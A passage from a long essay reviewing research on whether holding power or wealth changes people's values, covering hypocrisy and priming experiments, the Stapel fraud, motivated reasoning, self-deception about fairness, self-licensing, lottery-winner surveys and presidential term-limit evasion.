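| 4: keeping a stolen bicycle | High | 4.43 | 2.93 | +1.50 |
| 4: keeping a stolen bicycle | Low | 3.16 | 4.70 | −1.54 |
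| 5: bicycle, position deserved | High | 6.90 | 5.09 | +1.81 |
| 5: bicycle, position deserved | Low | 4.38 | 4.69 | −0.31 |
| 5: bicycle, position undeserved | High | 3.87 | 6.00 | −2.13 |
| 5: bicycle, position undeserved | Low | 4.29 | 5.07 | −0.79 |

Students who felt powerful went easier on themselves than on others, while students who felt powerless did not. But in the fifth experiment, students who recalled having power they had no right to were much harder on themselves than on others. Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky concluded that power produces hypocrisy through a sense of entitlement, and that the hypocrisy disappears without it.

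This result would matter a good deal for judging rulers if it held up. A ruler who comes to believe that they deserve to rule has already changed in a self-serving direction, and the new belief might then loosen the standards they apply to themselves. But the students were only remembering undeserved power, and none of them had to fight to keep it, so the result doesn't show that usurpers behave well. The experiment was also small, with 105 people divided into eight groups of about 13, and the double standard among those with deserved power narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

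### Stapel's fraud and the hypocrisy data

In 2011 three young researchers at Tilburg University reported irregularities in Stapel's data, which led to one of the largest fraud cases in psychology. Levelt, who chaired the inquiry, wrote that it examined all 137 of Stapel's publications and found fraud in 55 and serious evidence of it in 10 more. According to Callaway's *Massive Fraud Uncovered in Work by Social Psychologist*, Stapel would usually design an experiment with a colleague, offer to have contacts elsewhere collect the data, and return weeks later with an invented file. The inquiry's final report cleared his co-authors of direct involvement, according to *Levelt* (2012) in Univers, the Tilburg university newspaper.

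Whether the hypocrisy data can be trusted depends largely on who collected them. Lammers wrote on his university web page in October 2011 that he had gathered or personally overseen all the data reported there, and that he had left off one article he was unsure of. Univers' *All research done by Stapel under scrutiny* (2011) compared publication lists and identified the missing article as a different paper on power. In a later statement quoted in *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, Lammers said that the inquiry had cleared all his work on power and that his one paper with false data was about racism in legal decisions. These assurances come mainly from Lammers himself, though Callaway reports that the inquiry's first report also placed his doctoral dissertation above suspicion.

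The hypocrisy paper contains a mistake in its main statistical test for experiment 4. The degrees of freedom, which depend on sample size, match a study with 74 participants, but only 42 took part. A copying error is the most likely explanation, because the rest of the test agrees with the printed averages.

Even honest data can mislead if researchers publish only the experiments that work. Greg Francis checked for this in *The frequency of excess success for articles in Psychological Science* (2014), using articles from 2009 to 2012 that each reported several experiments. Small experiments should sometimes fail even when the effect is real, so an unbroken run of successes is suspicious. Francis found problems in 36 of 44 articles. *Francis’s Audit of Multiple-Study Articles in Psychological Science in 2009-2012*, a post on Replication Index, a blog highly critical of social psychology, estimates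 that only about 16 percent of the experiments in those articles would succeed if someone repeated them. The hypocrisy paper appeared in that journal during the same period and shows the same pattern, with five small experiments that all supported the theory, several of them barely.

### When priming fails

Four of the five hypocrisy experiments relied on priming, in which a researcher uses a memory, a word or some other cue to put people in a certain state of mind. Asking people to remember a time they were in charge is much easier than putting them in charge, and much of the research on power relies on it. In *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell tested two common priming methods in preregistered studies. Neither made people feel significantly more or less powerful. In a third study, a modified memory task did change how powerful people felt,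 but those who felt powerful cared no less about their reputations than the other participants.

Other replications have also had poor results. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* repeated an experiment by Lammers, Stapel and a colleague with 295 participants, compared with 113 in the original. It did not find the predicted effect of power on approaching rewards, and it only partly reproduced an effect on stereotyping, which was much smaller. *From Power to Inaction*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, records another failure in a power study. FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy* records a failed attempt to replicate the 2007 study from which Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky adapted their measure of hypocrisy. Because that study was about group membership, the failure weakens the method more than the claim about power.

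Lammers, Dubois and colleagues defended the memory task in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (2017), arguing that it works only when the memory comes easily. Someone who struggles to recall being in charge may conclude that they are not powerful, and the exercise backfires. In one experiment, 100 Americans recalled having or lacking power and then answered the speeding question from 2010. On average, recalling power made no significant difference. It made speeding seem more acceptable to people who found the memory easy to recall, but the effect tended to reverse among those who found it hard.

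The explanation is reasonable, but if the effect disappears on average, there must be some special reason why the original experiments found it so regularly. People who easily remember being in charge may also differ in other ways, for instance by holding more power in daily life. Lammers and colleagues recognised this and ran a further experiment that asked people for either two memories or eight, but it measured confidence, not ethics. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) describes what happened to a similar defence in research on whether thinking about old age makes people walk more slowly. Researchers published failures to reproduce the effect as discoveries about when it occurs. Later preregistered studies mostly failed as well, and the researchers largely gave up the subject.

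Recalling a position of power is also a weak substitute for holding one. Ten years as president might change someone's morals even if writing a few sentences about a past holiday job does not. The failed replications remove much of the experimental support for the idea that power corrupts, but they give little reason to think it is false.

### Whether power changes people or reveals them

Sabey compares power to caffeine, which heightens what is already there. On this view, power makes considerate people more helpful and aggressive people more aggressive. MacLellan describes supporting evidence from a 2001 experiment on power by Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh, in which participants divided work between themselves and people who were absent. Those who tended to see relationships as exchanges left more of the work to the others, while those who felt responsible for other people took on more themselves.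 If power only heightens traits that people already have, it does not change a leader's values.

Another explanation, which Acton's view of great men hinted at, is selection. If corrupt people are more likely to gain power, a whole political class can look corrupted by it even if no politician ever changes. In the interview *Why do corrupt people end up in power?* (2022), the political scientist Brian Klaas argues that power does make people worse, but that people who are already corrupt are also more likely to seek it. In *Does power corrupt?*, acotra gives the example of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who in the writer's view was just as ruthless before he made his billions as after.

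Experiments can rule out selection, because the researcher decides who gets power. Kipnis's supervisors were all business students, so selection cannot explain why those with power thought less of their workers than those without it. But using business students may limit whom the result applies to. MacLellan cites a 1973 finding that business students scored higher than working managers on a test of willingness to manipulate others, and people who are more willing to do so may respond to power differently.

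Outside the laboratory, all of these explanations can be true of the same person. An ambitious man may seek office, lose his inhibitions there, and come to believe sincerely that the country needs him. To separate these effects, a researcher would have to know what he valued before he had power, when he had no reason to pretend. The researcher would then have to follow both him and similar people who never gained power.

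Hardly any of this research tests whether power changes people's values lastingly. Most of the experiments assign people a role or have them recall having power, then measure within minutes what they do, feel or find acceptable. The ratings in the hypocrisy experiments come closest to measuring values, but a student who excuses their own speeding after a writing exercise may well have gone back to their usual opinion by the evening. The larger meta-analyses combine many such short-term results, which doesn't show whether the changes last. Museveni took more than twenty years to go from condemning leaders who overstay to defending long rule, while neither Kipnis nor Lammers followed anyone for even a year.

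## How people come to believe what suits them

Power corrupts someone's values only if they come to sincerely believe what suits them. Psychologists have studied two ways this could happen. One is motivated reasoning, in which people reason toward a conclusion they want. The other is self-licensing, in which people treat their past good deeds or good character as permission to do something questionable. The evidence for motivated reasoning is much better.

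### Reasoning toward a wanted conclusion

The standard account of motivated reasoning comes from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, by the psychologist Kunda (1990). She argued that people cannot believe whatever they like, because they accept a conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that seems good enough to persuade a neutral observer.

People's wish to believe something affects how they search for support, beginning with which memories come to mind. Kunda and two colleagues led some people to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was. When asked for memories of their own behaviour, the first group came up with more examples of introversion, and thought of them sooner. The wish also affects the standards people use. Most people think they are more sensitive than average, partly because they can define sensitivity by the qualities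 they have. This tendency shrinks when researchers give them a specific definition. Similarly, a president who has been in office for twenty years can define good leadership as experience.

People can then combine what they have remembered into new arguments. They do not notice that they have used only part of what they know, or that they might have defended the opposite view if they had wanted something different. Kunda borrowed the phrase "illusion of objectivity" to describe this.

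People shift their beliefs only as far as they can plausibly justify. In another of the introversion experiments, extraverts who heard that introversion was beneficial rated themselves as less extraverted, but still as much more extraverted than introverts did. In an older study, people who had endorsed a law limiting free speech became less opposed to it but still opposed it. One round of motivated reasoning therefore seems to move people only a short way. A reversal as large as Museveni's would probably take many rounds, each starting where the last one ended, and Kunda's evidence does not cover such sequences.

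Motivated reasoning can also change what people remember about themselves. People led to believe that brushing their teeth was unhealthy reported having brushed less often than people led to believe it was healthy. A ruler might similarly misremember his old principles and sincerely deny that they have changed.

Critics in the 1970s argued that such results could be explained without wishes, because people might reach flattering conclusions by applying what they already believed. Kunda replied with research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs or self-image. People who argue for something they oppose tend to become less opposed to it, but not when they can blame their discomfort on something else, which suggests that feelings are involved. This evidence became weaker in 2024, when David Vaidis and colleagues published a repeat of the classic experiment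 in 39 laboratories with almost 4,900 participants. Students who felt free to refuse to write an essay against their own views changed their attitudes no more than students who felt they had no choice, although the theory predicts that they would change more.

### Skilled reasoners and their advisers

If people stop when they run out of plausible justifications, those who are better at finding them should be able to go further. A clever president can defend conclusions that a less clever one would have to abandon. Presidents also have lawyers, economists and speechwriters who can supply arguments they would never have thought of on their own, and whose careers may depend on pleasing them.

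This follows from Kunda's account, but the evidence for it is indirect. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan writes that wishes can influence slow, systematic thinking as well as gut reactions, and that even expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they like the conclusion it supports. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, describe research on 2,000 civil trials in California, in which litigants and their lawyers often turned down settlement offers better than what they later got in court. Experienced lawyers and graduates of higher-ranked law schools made these mistakes as often as other lawyers.

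Presidents also spend much of their time arguing for their own side in public. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied experienced debaters at international competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. The debaters came to believe facts that favoured their assigned side and to feel more confident in its position. The effect persisted after an hour of hearing both sides, and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger. But it was smaller than in laboratory studies, so the paper does not support the idea that practised arguers fool themselves more.

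Having to answer to others may make people less likely to believe what suits them. Kunda describes experiments in which people reasoned more carefully, but only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgments to someone. A ruler whom nobody can question is not under this pressure. However, the people in those experiments had no reason to prefer one answer, so the results do not show whether accountability would restrain a ruler who badly wants a particular answer.

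### How a role changes what seems fair

The economists Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues tested whether having a stake in a dispute changes what people think is fair. They used a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Two people read the same 27 pages of evidence, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. Before bargaining, each wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement and what they thought the judge had awarded. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a version in which participants earned a dollar for guessing within $5,000 of the judge's award. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, with legal fees rising every five minutes. If they failed, the judge's actual award of $30,560 applied.

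In the first experiment that Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, the settlement plaintiffs considered fair was on average nearly $18,000 higher than the one defendants did. Plaintiffs also expected a higher award from the judge than defendants did, even though a biased guess could cost them a bonus. Each side remembered more arguments in its own favour than against it.

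That experiment left open whether bias prevented settlements or whether stubborn people were both more biased and worse at settling. In 1995 the researchers varied when people learned their roles. Some knew from the start, while others found out only after reading the case and making their estimates. When people knew their roles from the start, 28 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent when they learned them later. The later group's estimates were also much closer together. Knowing which side they were on seems to have affected how people read the evidence.

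Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment on computers. Again, fewer pairs settled when people knew their roles from the start, and the way each side weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole difference. They called the replication a success, but the effect was much smaller than in the original, and their own Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect. The direction of the original result is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

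Making people think about the other side's case may reduce the bias. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, asked half of a group of 98 business students to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining. This reduced the average gap between the two sides' predictions of the award from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35 to 4 percent. Telling people about the bias had not helped in earlier work; they expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

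Later work suggests that the remedy helps less with values. In Stark and Milyavsky's experiment, 468 law students played lawyers for one side of a personal injury case. Listing the weaknesses in their case made their predictions of the judge's decision less biased, but their views of a fair settlement stayed biased. This may be because thinking about how a prediction could turn out wrong makes people cautious, while no court award can show them that their idea of fairness was wrong. If this result applies to politics, a president asked to list the arguments against staying in office might become more realistic about the risks without becoming less sure of the right to stay.

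### Taking more than a fair share

People in a lawsuit are supposed to take sides. The economist Konow (2000), in *Fair Shares*, studied people who had no such role and could simply decide how much money to keep. He assumed that they care about money and fairness, and that they can also deceive themselves about what is fair. With the symbols simplified, his model says that a person chooses how much to take and what to believe so as to get the highest value of

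U = v(y) − f(y − b) − c(b − e)

Here y is the amount the person takes, b is the amount they believe is fair to take, and e is the amount they would consider fair if they had no stake. The first term is the satisfaction of having the money, the second is the discomfort of taking more than seems fair, and the third is the burden of self-deception, such as the effort of finding excuses.

Someone who takes too much can reduce the discomfort by raising b, but this takes more self-deception. The model predicts that people who are more sensitive to unfairness will take less but distort their beliefs more. A conscientious ruler, for example, needs to believe that staying in office is right, while a ruler who does not care about fairness has no such need. It also predicts that people will take more, and believe that more is fair, when self-deception is easier, as it would be for a ruler whose advisers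 supply good excuses.

Konow tested these ideas on 360 students. In the relevant part of the experiment, pairs of students in separate rooms each prepared ten letters for mailing. The experimenter credited one student with 55 to 75 cents a letter and the other with 25 to 45 cents, and told them the difference was arbitrary. A student called the dictator then divided the pair's total.

When the dictators had no stake, 21 of 24 split the money equally. But 36 dictators who had the higher credit and were dividing money with their partner took an average of 59 percent. Those who divided it unfairly took an average of 73 percent.

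Konow then asked the same 36 dictators to divide money between two strangers, one of whom had a high credit like their own. The dictators now had nothing to gain, so he took their decisions as a measure of what they had come to believe was fair. Those who had been unfair earlier gave the stranger with the high credit an average of 59 percent, which was less than they had taken for themselves but more than neutral judges thought fair.

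Konow calculated that self-deception accounted for 57 percent of the unfairness. This figure averages the individual results of dictators who took more than half for themselves and whose second decision fitted his theory. The percentages he reports imply that there were only 17 of them. Konow acknowledged that some may also have repeated their first division to look consistent. The experiment is good evidence that some people change their idea of fairness to suit themselves within a few minutes, but it is a poor measure of how much of their unfairness this explains.

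### Choosing not to know

People can also avoid the conflict by not finding out whether they are harming anyone. In the basic version of the dictator game in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), the dictator chose between $6 for themselves and $1 for another person, or $5 each. About three quarters chose the equal split.

In another version, the dictators could see that they would get $6 or $5, but not what the other person would get. The $6 option was equally likely to leave the other person with $1 or with $5. The dictators could find out which for free by clicking a button, but 44 percent did not. When the $6 option would leave the other person with $1, only 38 percent of dictators chose the fair $5 option. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result when the researchers did not know who had made which choice. In 2023 Linh Vu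 and colleagues combined later studies of this kind and found that about 40 percent of people avoided the information. When people could avoid it, altruistic choices were about 16 percentage points less common than when everyone received it.

Someone who doesn't press the button may not have changed their values. They may still think that harming others for a dollar is wrong, while making sure they never learn that they are doing it. A ruler who stops reading reports from prisons could still sincerely condemn torture. A check for changes in the ruler's stated values would find none, even though those values no longer restrain what the ruler does.

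### Moral credits and moral credentials

Psychologists describe two versions of self-licensing, both based on a person's moral record. With moral credits, good deeds offset bad ones. A minister who has worked unpaid for years may take a bribe, know that it is wrong, and feel that the good they have done still outweighs it. With moral credentials, a good record changes how the person interprets the act. A minister who is sure they are honest may see the same payment as a gift from a friend.

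Only moral credentials lead directly to a sincere belief that the act is acceptable. A minister who relies on moral credits still accepts the old standard but feels entitled to break it, so the minister's values have not changed.

Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published the best-known experiments on moral credentials in 2001. In one, students first chose among applicants for a consulting job. For some students, the best applicant was a Black man, and most of them picked him. All the students then considered a police job in a town where white officers were hostile to Black colleagues. Those who had the chance to choose a Black applicant for the first job were more willing to say that the police job suited a white person better. In another experiment, the effect appeared even when the person receiving the second answer did not know about the first, which suggests that the students were reassuring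 themselves as well as protecting their reputation.

In 2015 Irene Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies of self-licensing, with 7,397 participants in total, and estimated an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who had just done or recalled something good would behave worse than a random person who had not about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. Published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that journals had been rejecting weak results or that researchers had not been submitting them.

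The effect has looked smaller since then. Blanken and other colleagues had already failed three times, once with 940 participants, to replicate an experiment in which writing about one's own good qualities reduced donations and cooperation. In 2019 Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott used two methods to correct the earlier research for publication bias. One reduced the average effect to 0.18 standard deviations and the other to slightly below zero. They thought the true effect might lie between these figures.

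A 2025 meta-analysis by Amanda Rotella and colleagues covered more than 100 experiments, with over 20,000 participants, on self-licensing, the tendency to behave worse after doing a good deed. The effect was about 0.6 standard deviations when other people could observe the good deed, but less than 0.2 when nobody could. This suggests that self-licensing is mainly about reputation. People may expect to get away with more after others have seen them behave well, without becoming more convinced that what they do is right.

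The remaining average effect is therefore small, and in private it may be close to zero. Almost all these experiments involve minor good deeds followed within an hour by minor bad ones, so they cannot show whether ten years in prison for a cause gives a leader a lasting sense of permission. The effect on a leader could be larger, because such a record is public and far more impressive than anything a student does in a laboratory, but nobody has measured it.

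### The need to deserve good fortune

The sociologist Max Weber suggested a more general reason why powerful people come to believe that they should have power. In an essay on the world religions first published in 1915, he wrote that a fortunate man is seldom satisfied with being fortunate. He also "needs to know that he has a right to his good fortune", and above all that he deserves it compared with others. Weber thought religions had met this need for rulers, the rich and the healthy by treating their good fortune as a sign of merit or divine favour.

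If he was right, holding office is enough to make a president start looking for an argument for staying there. Someone who had come to power by luck would feel the same need, perhaps more strongly, since they have less of an answer for anyone who asks why they should rule.

Weber generalised from history and did not test the claim, but Konow's experiment comes close to a small test of part of it. Dictators with higher credits owed them entirely to chance, and Konow had told them so. Yet one of them wrote afterwards of having believed "that I was getting more money for a reason". When dictators later divided money between strangers, they favoured the stranger in their own position by about four percentage points more for every extra ten cents of credit per letter. But the size of the credit had no clear effect on how much they took for themselves, and nearly half of the dictators who fitted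 Konow's theory divided the money fairly both times. Many fortunate people may need to feel deserving, but this experiment gives no reason to think that all of them do.

### From sacrifice to office

These mechanisms could work together. Suppose a commander spends ten years fighting a dictatorship, loses friends and a brother, and then becomes president, promising to leave after one term. The table shows how she might come to think she must stay.

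| What she comes to think | How she might get there | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "I sacrificed for the cause." | It is true, but she remembers her own sacrifices more readily than other people's. | Good evidence that wishes affect what people remember about themselves |
| "So I would never harm it." | Her record becomes a credential and makes her doubtful acts look innocent. | Weak, because the average effect is small and seems to depend on being seen |
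| "I have earned this position." | She gives most weight to the contributions that she made. | Good for dividing money or settling a claim, conjecture for political office |
| "I don't need to hear the complaints." | She avoids reports that would show whom her government is hurting. | Good for small choices in experiments, conjecture for rulers |
| "Nobody else could do this." | She defends her record in speeches and her advisers supply arguments. | Some, from debaters who came to believe their assigned side |
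| "The cause needs me in office." | She turns her doubts about possible successors into a principle about who should rule. | Conjecture |

A president can come to believe what suits her without going through every step. One who has made no sacrifices could begin with the belief that nobody else is capable, and one who reads every complaint might still conclude that she has earned her position.

The last two beliefs are partly factual, and she may be right, so reaching them would not prove that her values had changed. The studies of fairness come closest to showing such a change, because participants changed their idea of a fair share when they had something to gain. But they were dividing small sums or bargaining over someone else's accident, and the researchers did not check whether they held the same views a year later.

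## Do values follow gains in wealth and office?

Konow's dictators gained their advantage by chance but held it for less than an hour. Lotteries, slow courts and a military draft have randomly changed other people's circumstances in ways that lasted for years, and researchers have later asked those people their views. Without chance, a link between wealth and opinion could reflect selection, because people who dislike wealth taxes, for example, may try harder to get rich. Lottery winners are drawn regardless of their opinions, so any difference that appears afterwards probably comes from the prize.

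### Swedish lottery winners

The most careful study of this kind is *Pocketbook Politics* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2024). In autumn 2016, Sweden's statistics agency sent the study's questionnaire to about 4,800 lottery players, and 69 percent answered. Some had won nothing, many had won a few thousand dollars, and a few had won more than a million. The draws were held 5 to 22 years earlier. The covering letter did not mention lotteries, so winners had no particular reason to think about their prize as they answered.

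People who buy many tickets win more often, and they may hold different opinions from people who buy few. The researchers therefore compared players only within groups where chance alone had decided the size of the prize. In a scratch-card lottery, each group contained people who had won the same type of prize in the same year under the same rules. In a subscription lottery, they matched each big winner with four players of the same sex and age who had bought the same number of tickets that month and won nothing. In simplified form, they estimated

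attitude = α × prize + group effect + personal characteristics + error

where α is the change in attitude for each $100,000 won. The table shows α for the seven outcomes they had chosen in advance, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean answers that lean to the right or suit a winner's interests. The true effect probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

| Outcome | Effect per $100,000 | Standard error |
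|---|---|---|
| Opposition to taxes on capital | +0.044 | 0.016 |
| Preference for taxing labour more than capital | +0.006 | 0.015 |
| Preference for private over public provision | +0.009 | 0.017 |
| Opposition to redistribution | −0.001 | 0.016 |
| Placing oneself on the political right | +0.022 | 0.015 |
| Belief that success comes from hard work | −0.028 | 0.018 |
| Self-serving moral values | +0.005 | 0.015 |

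Only the first effect is clearly different from zero. Sweden had abolished its taxes on wealth, property and inheritance between 2005 and 2008, and winners were more opposed than other players to bringing back each of them. The shift was largest for the wealth tax, at 0.057 standard deviations per $100,000 won, and this was the only result that stayed statistically significant when the researchers corrected for having asked 21 policy questions. They assumed that the effect on capital taxes as a group grows in proportion to the prize. On that assumption, someone who had won $1 million would be more opposed than a similar person who had won nothing about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if money made no difference.

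Winners' attitudes changed most toward the tax that stood to cost them the most. The old wealth tax would have cost someone with a $100,000 prize up to $803 a year. The existing tax on income from capital cost such a winner about $343 more than before, and winners showed no detectable change of opinion about it.

The shift also seems to fade as winners spend the money. Brännlund and colleagues estimated that each $100,000 won would make someone surveyed immediately afterward 0.108 standard deviations more opposed to capital taxes, more than twice the average effect. Opposition roughly followed the taxable wealth that winners still had. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the decline over time was not statistically significant. But if the fading is real, most winners did not come to believe that wealth taxes are unjust, since that belief should have outlasted the money. They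 seem to have disliked the tax for about as long as they would have had to pay it.

The survey's moral questions were the most direct test of whether money changes values. An earlier theory predicted that people who suddenly become rich buy more of the things they used to disapprove of, and then relax their disapproval. But large prizes made no detectable difference to how defensible winners considered various kinds of behaviour. Winners also didn't come to believe more strongly that success depends on hard work. If anything, they attributed more of it to luck, perhaps because their own wealth so obviously came from luck. A president who has won a war or an election can feel deserving much more easily, so the lottery results may understate how much good fortune changes people who can claim to have earned it.

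Winning may still change people's general outlook slightly. Most of the small effects are towards right-wing views, and in another unplanned analysis, support for conventional right-wing parties rose by about 1.5 percentage points per $100,000 won. One exception is that winners seemed slightly keener on a six-hour working day, which left-wing Swedes tend to favour. Earlier research had found that winners cut their working hours, so this exception suggests that interests matter more than ideology, but the evidence for it is weak.

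### Why British winners seem to change more

Doherty, Gerber and Green (2006) had already found much the same pattern in the United States. They interviewed 342 people who had won a lottery in an eastern state between 1983 and 2000. Winners of larger prizes were more hostile to estate taxes, which fall on what people leave when they die, but only marginally more hostile to redistribution. Their broader views on inequality and social insurance hardly differed. In a passage that Econlib quotes, the researchers report that answers to three of four general questions about social hierarchy leaned the opposite way from what they had expected.

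*Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?* (Powdthavee and Oswald, 2014) reached a much stronger conclusion from annual interviews with the same British people. Among those who had not supported the Conservatives the year before, nearly 18 percent of people who had won £500 or more in the lottery switched to the party, compared with 13 percent of people who had won nothing. Larger wins were associated with larger shifts, mostly among men.

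The result is puzzling because the wins were so small. The average win was £223, and only 541 wins in the main analysis reached £500. A few hundred pounds gives people little financial reason to want lower taxes. Brännlund and colleagues found the British effects to be orders of magnitude larger than ordinary differences in opinion between richer and poorer people. The comparison of people who switched also included only 354 winners, so sampling error alone could move the 18 percent figure by about four points in either direction.

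Powdthavee and Oswald could not see how many tickets anyone had bought, so they compared each person with the same person in other years. This removes fixed differences in personality, but not changes that come at the same time as the win. A man who gets a better job may start to bet more and also start to vote Conservative, and he will then look like someone whose winnings changed his politics. Timing may also explain part of the disagreement, because people answered the British survey in the year they won and the Swedish one after they had spent much of the money. But even if the effect fades, that cannot explain why such small sums had such large effects in the British survey, so the Swedish result deserves more weight.

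In the British paper, Powdthavee and Oswald also claim that money makes people more likely to agree that ordinary people already get a fair share of the nation's wealth. This is closer to a claim about values. In their discussion, however, they link this finding to rises in total household income. Those rises mostly come from work or marriage rather than chance, so the finding cannot show that money changed anyone's idea of fairness.

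### Draft numbers and land titles

Chance events that have nothing to do with money can change people's political views. In December 1969 the United States government drew birth dates at random to decide the order in which young men would be drafted during the Vietnam War. Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker studied the effects in *Caught in the Draft* (2011), using a survey of people first interviewed in 1965, as they were finishing high school. Men with low numbers, who were likely to be drafted, became more opposed to the war, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic than men with high numbers. They were also more likely to abandon the party they had supported as teenagers, and traces of the difference remained in interviews from the 1990s.

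This is better evidence of a lasting change of outlook than any of the lottery studies, and the change suited the men's interests. But none of them had gained power, and a low number also gave them a reason to think harder about whether the war was justified. They were young enough that their political views were still forming, and most people who gain high office are well past that age.

Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky, in *The Formation of Beliefs* (2007), studied poor families in Argentina whose chance of owning their land depended on whether its original owners went to court. In 1981 about 1,800 families occupied wasteland on the edge of Buenos Aires, thinking it belonged to the state, but it had thirteen private owners. The provincial government passed a law in 1984 to buy the land and give it to the squatters. Eight owners accepted the compensation, and families on their land received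 legal titles from 1989 onwards. Five owners went to court, and four of those cases were still undecided two decades later. Neighbours who had arrived together and lived in similar conditions therefore ended up with different rights, for reasons they could not have foreseen.

The researchers surveyed households in the main settlement in 2003 and concentrated on 313 that had arrived before the owners made their decisions. They asked whether people can succeed without the support of a large group, whether money is important for happiness, whether effort is rewarded and whether others can be trusted. They combined the answers into an index of beliefs that favour a free market. *Property Rights and Beliefs*, an early draft by Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2004), reported that squatters without titles scored 78 percent of the Buenos Aires average, while those with titles scored 98 percent.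 People with titles were indistinguishable from the general population on this index, although they were far poorer.

That difference is large, and it appeared many years after most of the families had received their titles. It is less clear whether it is self-serving. Homeowners have a stake in property rights, but believing that money matters for happiness does little for their wealth or safety. The beliefs may have come from the owners' new position rather than their interests, a distinction Elster drew. A family that nobody can evict also has better reason to think it can get ahead by its own efforts. Di Tella and colleagues saw some signs that people were adjusting their beliefs to suit themselves, but they could not establish how the titles had affected those beliefs.

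Brännlund and colleagues asked the Swedish winners similar questions about trust, money and succeeding alone. The titles had made a difference on all three subjects, but the prizes made none. Brännlund and colleagues also contrast their findings with a housing lottery in Ethiopia, whose winners came to see luck as less important to economic success. A secure home may change how poor families see the world in a way that extra money does not for people who are already comfortable. If so, the size of a financial gain doesn't reliably predict how much it will change someone's beliefs.

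### A card game with rigged rules

Unlike lottery winners, rulers often have to defend the rules that put them in office. In *It's not just how the game is played*, Molina, Bucca and Macy (2019) tested how winning affects people's view of the rules. About 1,000 people each played seven rounds of a simple card game against an opponent. Everyone received $2.50 for taking part, and the winner received another $5. The game required almost no skill, so luck and the rules decided who won.

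Between rounds, the players swapped one or two cards. In one version of the game, the winner of the last round gave the loser their best card and took the loser's worst, which helped the loser catch up. In another, the winner took the loser's best card and gave their own worst, which made it easier to win again. In a third, the players swapped cards at random. The researchers randomly assigned people to these versions and explained the rules to them.

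Borenstein reports in *Winners overlook rigged games' lack of fairness, study finds* that 60 percent of winners thought the game was fair, compared with 30 percent of losers. Winners were also three times as likely as losers to attribute the result to talent. This factual mistake may explain much of their moral judgment, since a result seems fairer if the better player won. Kandul and Nikolaychuk (2023), in *I win it's fair, you win it's not*, found a similar bias when a random procedure that looked like a contest decided who could divide some money.

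However, both winners and losers became less likely to call the game fair as the swaps did more to decide the outcome, and the drop was steeper among winners. Far fewer winners defended the game when the rules gave them two of the loser's best cards instead of one. Winners were still more likely than losers to call it fair when the rules favoured them most, but the difference was smaller. This result fits well with Kunda's idea that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, because it is hard for winners to credit their own talent when two good cards change hands in plain view after every round.

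Political advantages are usually less visible. In *It's not just how the game is played*, a summary of the experiment in TheScienceBreaker, the researchers speculate that successful and unsuccessful people may disagree even more in real life, where unequal opportunities are harder to see. A president whose allies own the television stations can more easily believe the victory was fair than one whose officials stuff ballot boxes. But the players were judging a game they had just learned, and nobody asked them about it again later. The experiment shows that winning affects judgments of fairness, but not whether it changes a person's general idea of fairness.

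### Presidents who reach their last term

Wealth is also a limited substitute for power. A lottery winner cannot dismiss critics, has no staff to supply arguments, and does not have to justify ruling over anyone. Brännlund and colleagues found that large prizes did not make people more likely to stand for office. Research on officeholders deals with power directly, but chance seldom decides who holds office, and most of the evidence concerns what politicians do and say in public.

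Mila Versteeg and colleagues, in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), studied presidents around the world since 2000. About a third of those who reached their term limit tried to stay in power. None ignored the constitution outright. Most tried to amend it, while others adopted a new constitution and restarted the count of their terms, asked a court to reinterpret the limit, or put a loyal substitute in office. The attempts that failed usually did so because of widespread public resistance, not court rulings.

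Evo Morales of Bolivia used several of these arguments. In 2008, while negotiating a new constitution that allowed two consecutive terms, he agreed that his current term would count toward the limit and that he would not run in 2014. A court later ruled that that term did not count because it had begun under the old constitution, and he ran and won. In 2016 voters narrowly rejected an amendment that would have let him run again. The following year the constitutional court ruled that the term limit violated politicians' human right to stand for election, and he ran in 2019.

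Morales's public position clearly changed in a direction that suited him, but it is much harder to tell whether his values changed. A president can argue that an earlier term does not count without having a view on whether long rule is good. The argument from human rights does express a value, but a politician who had come to hold it would also have to defend a hated rival's right to run indefinitely. Museveni went further than most by eventually praising long rule itself.

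The one-third figure therefore doesn't measure how often power corrupts presidents' values. Some presidents who tried to stay had surely wanted to from the beginning, and some who left without trying may have come to believe they ought to stay but expected to fail. Still, most presidents who reached their term limit made no recorded attempt to evade it, which is evidence against the idea that holding the highest office nearly always turns people against giving it up.

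### Opinions that change with the party in power

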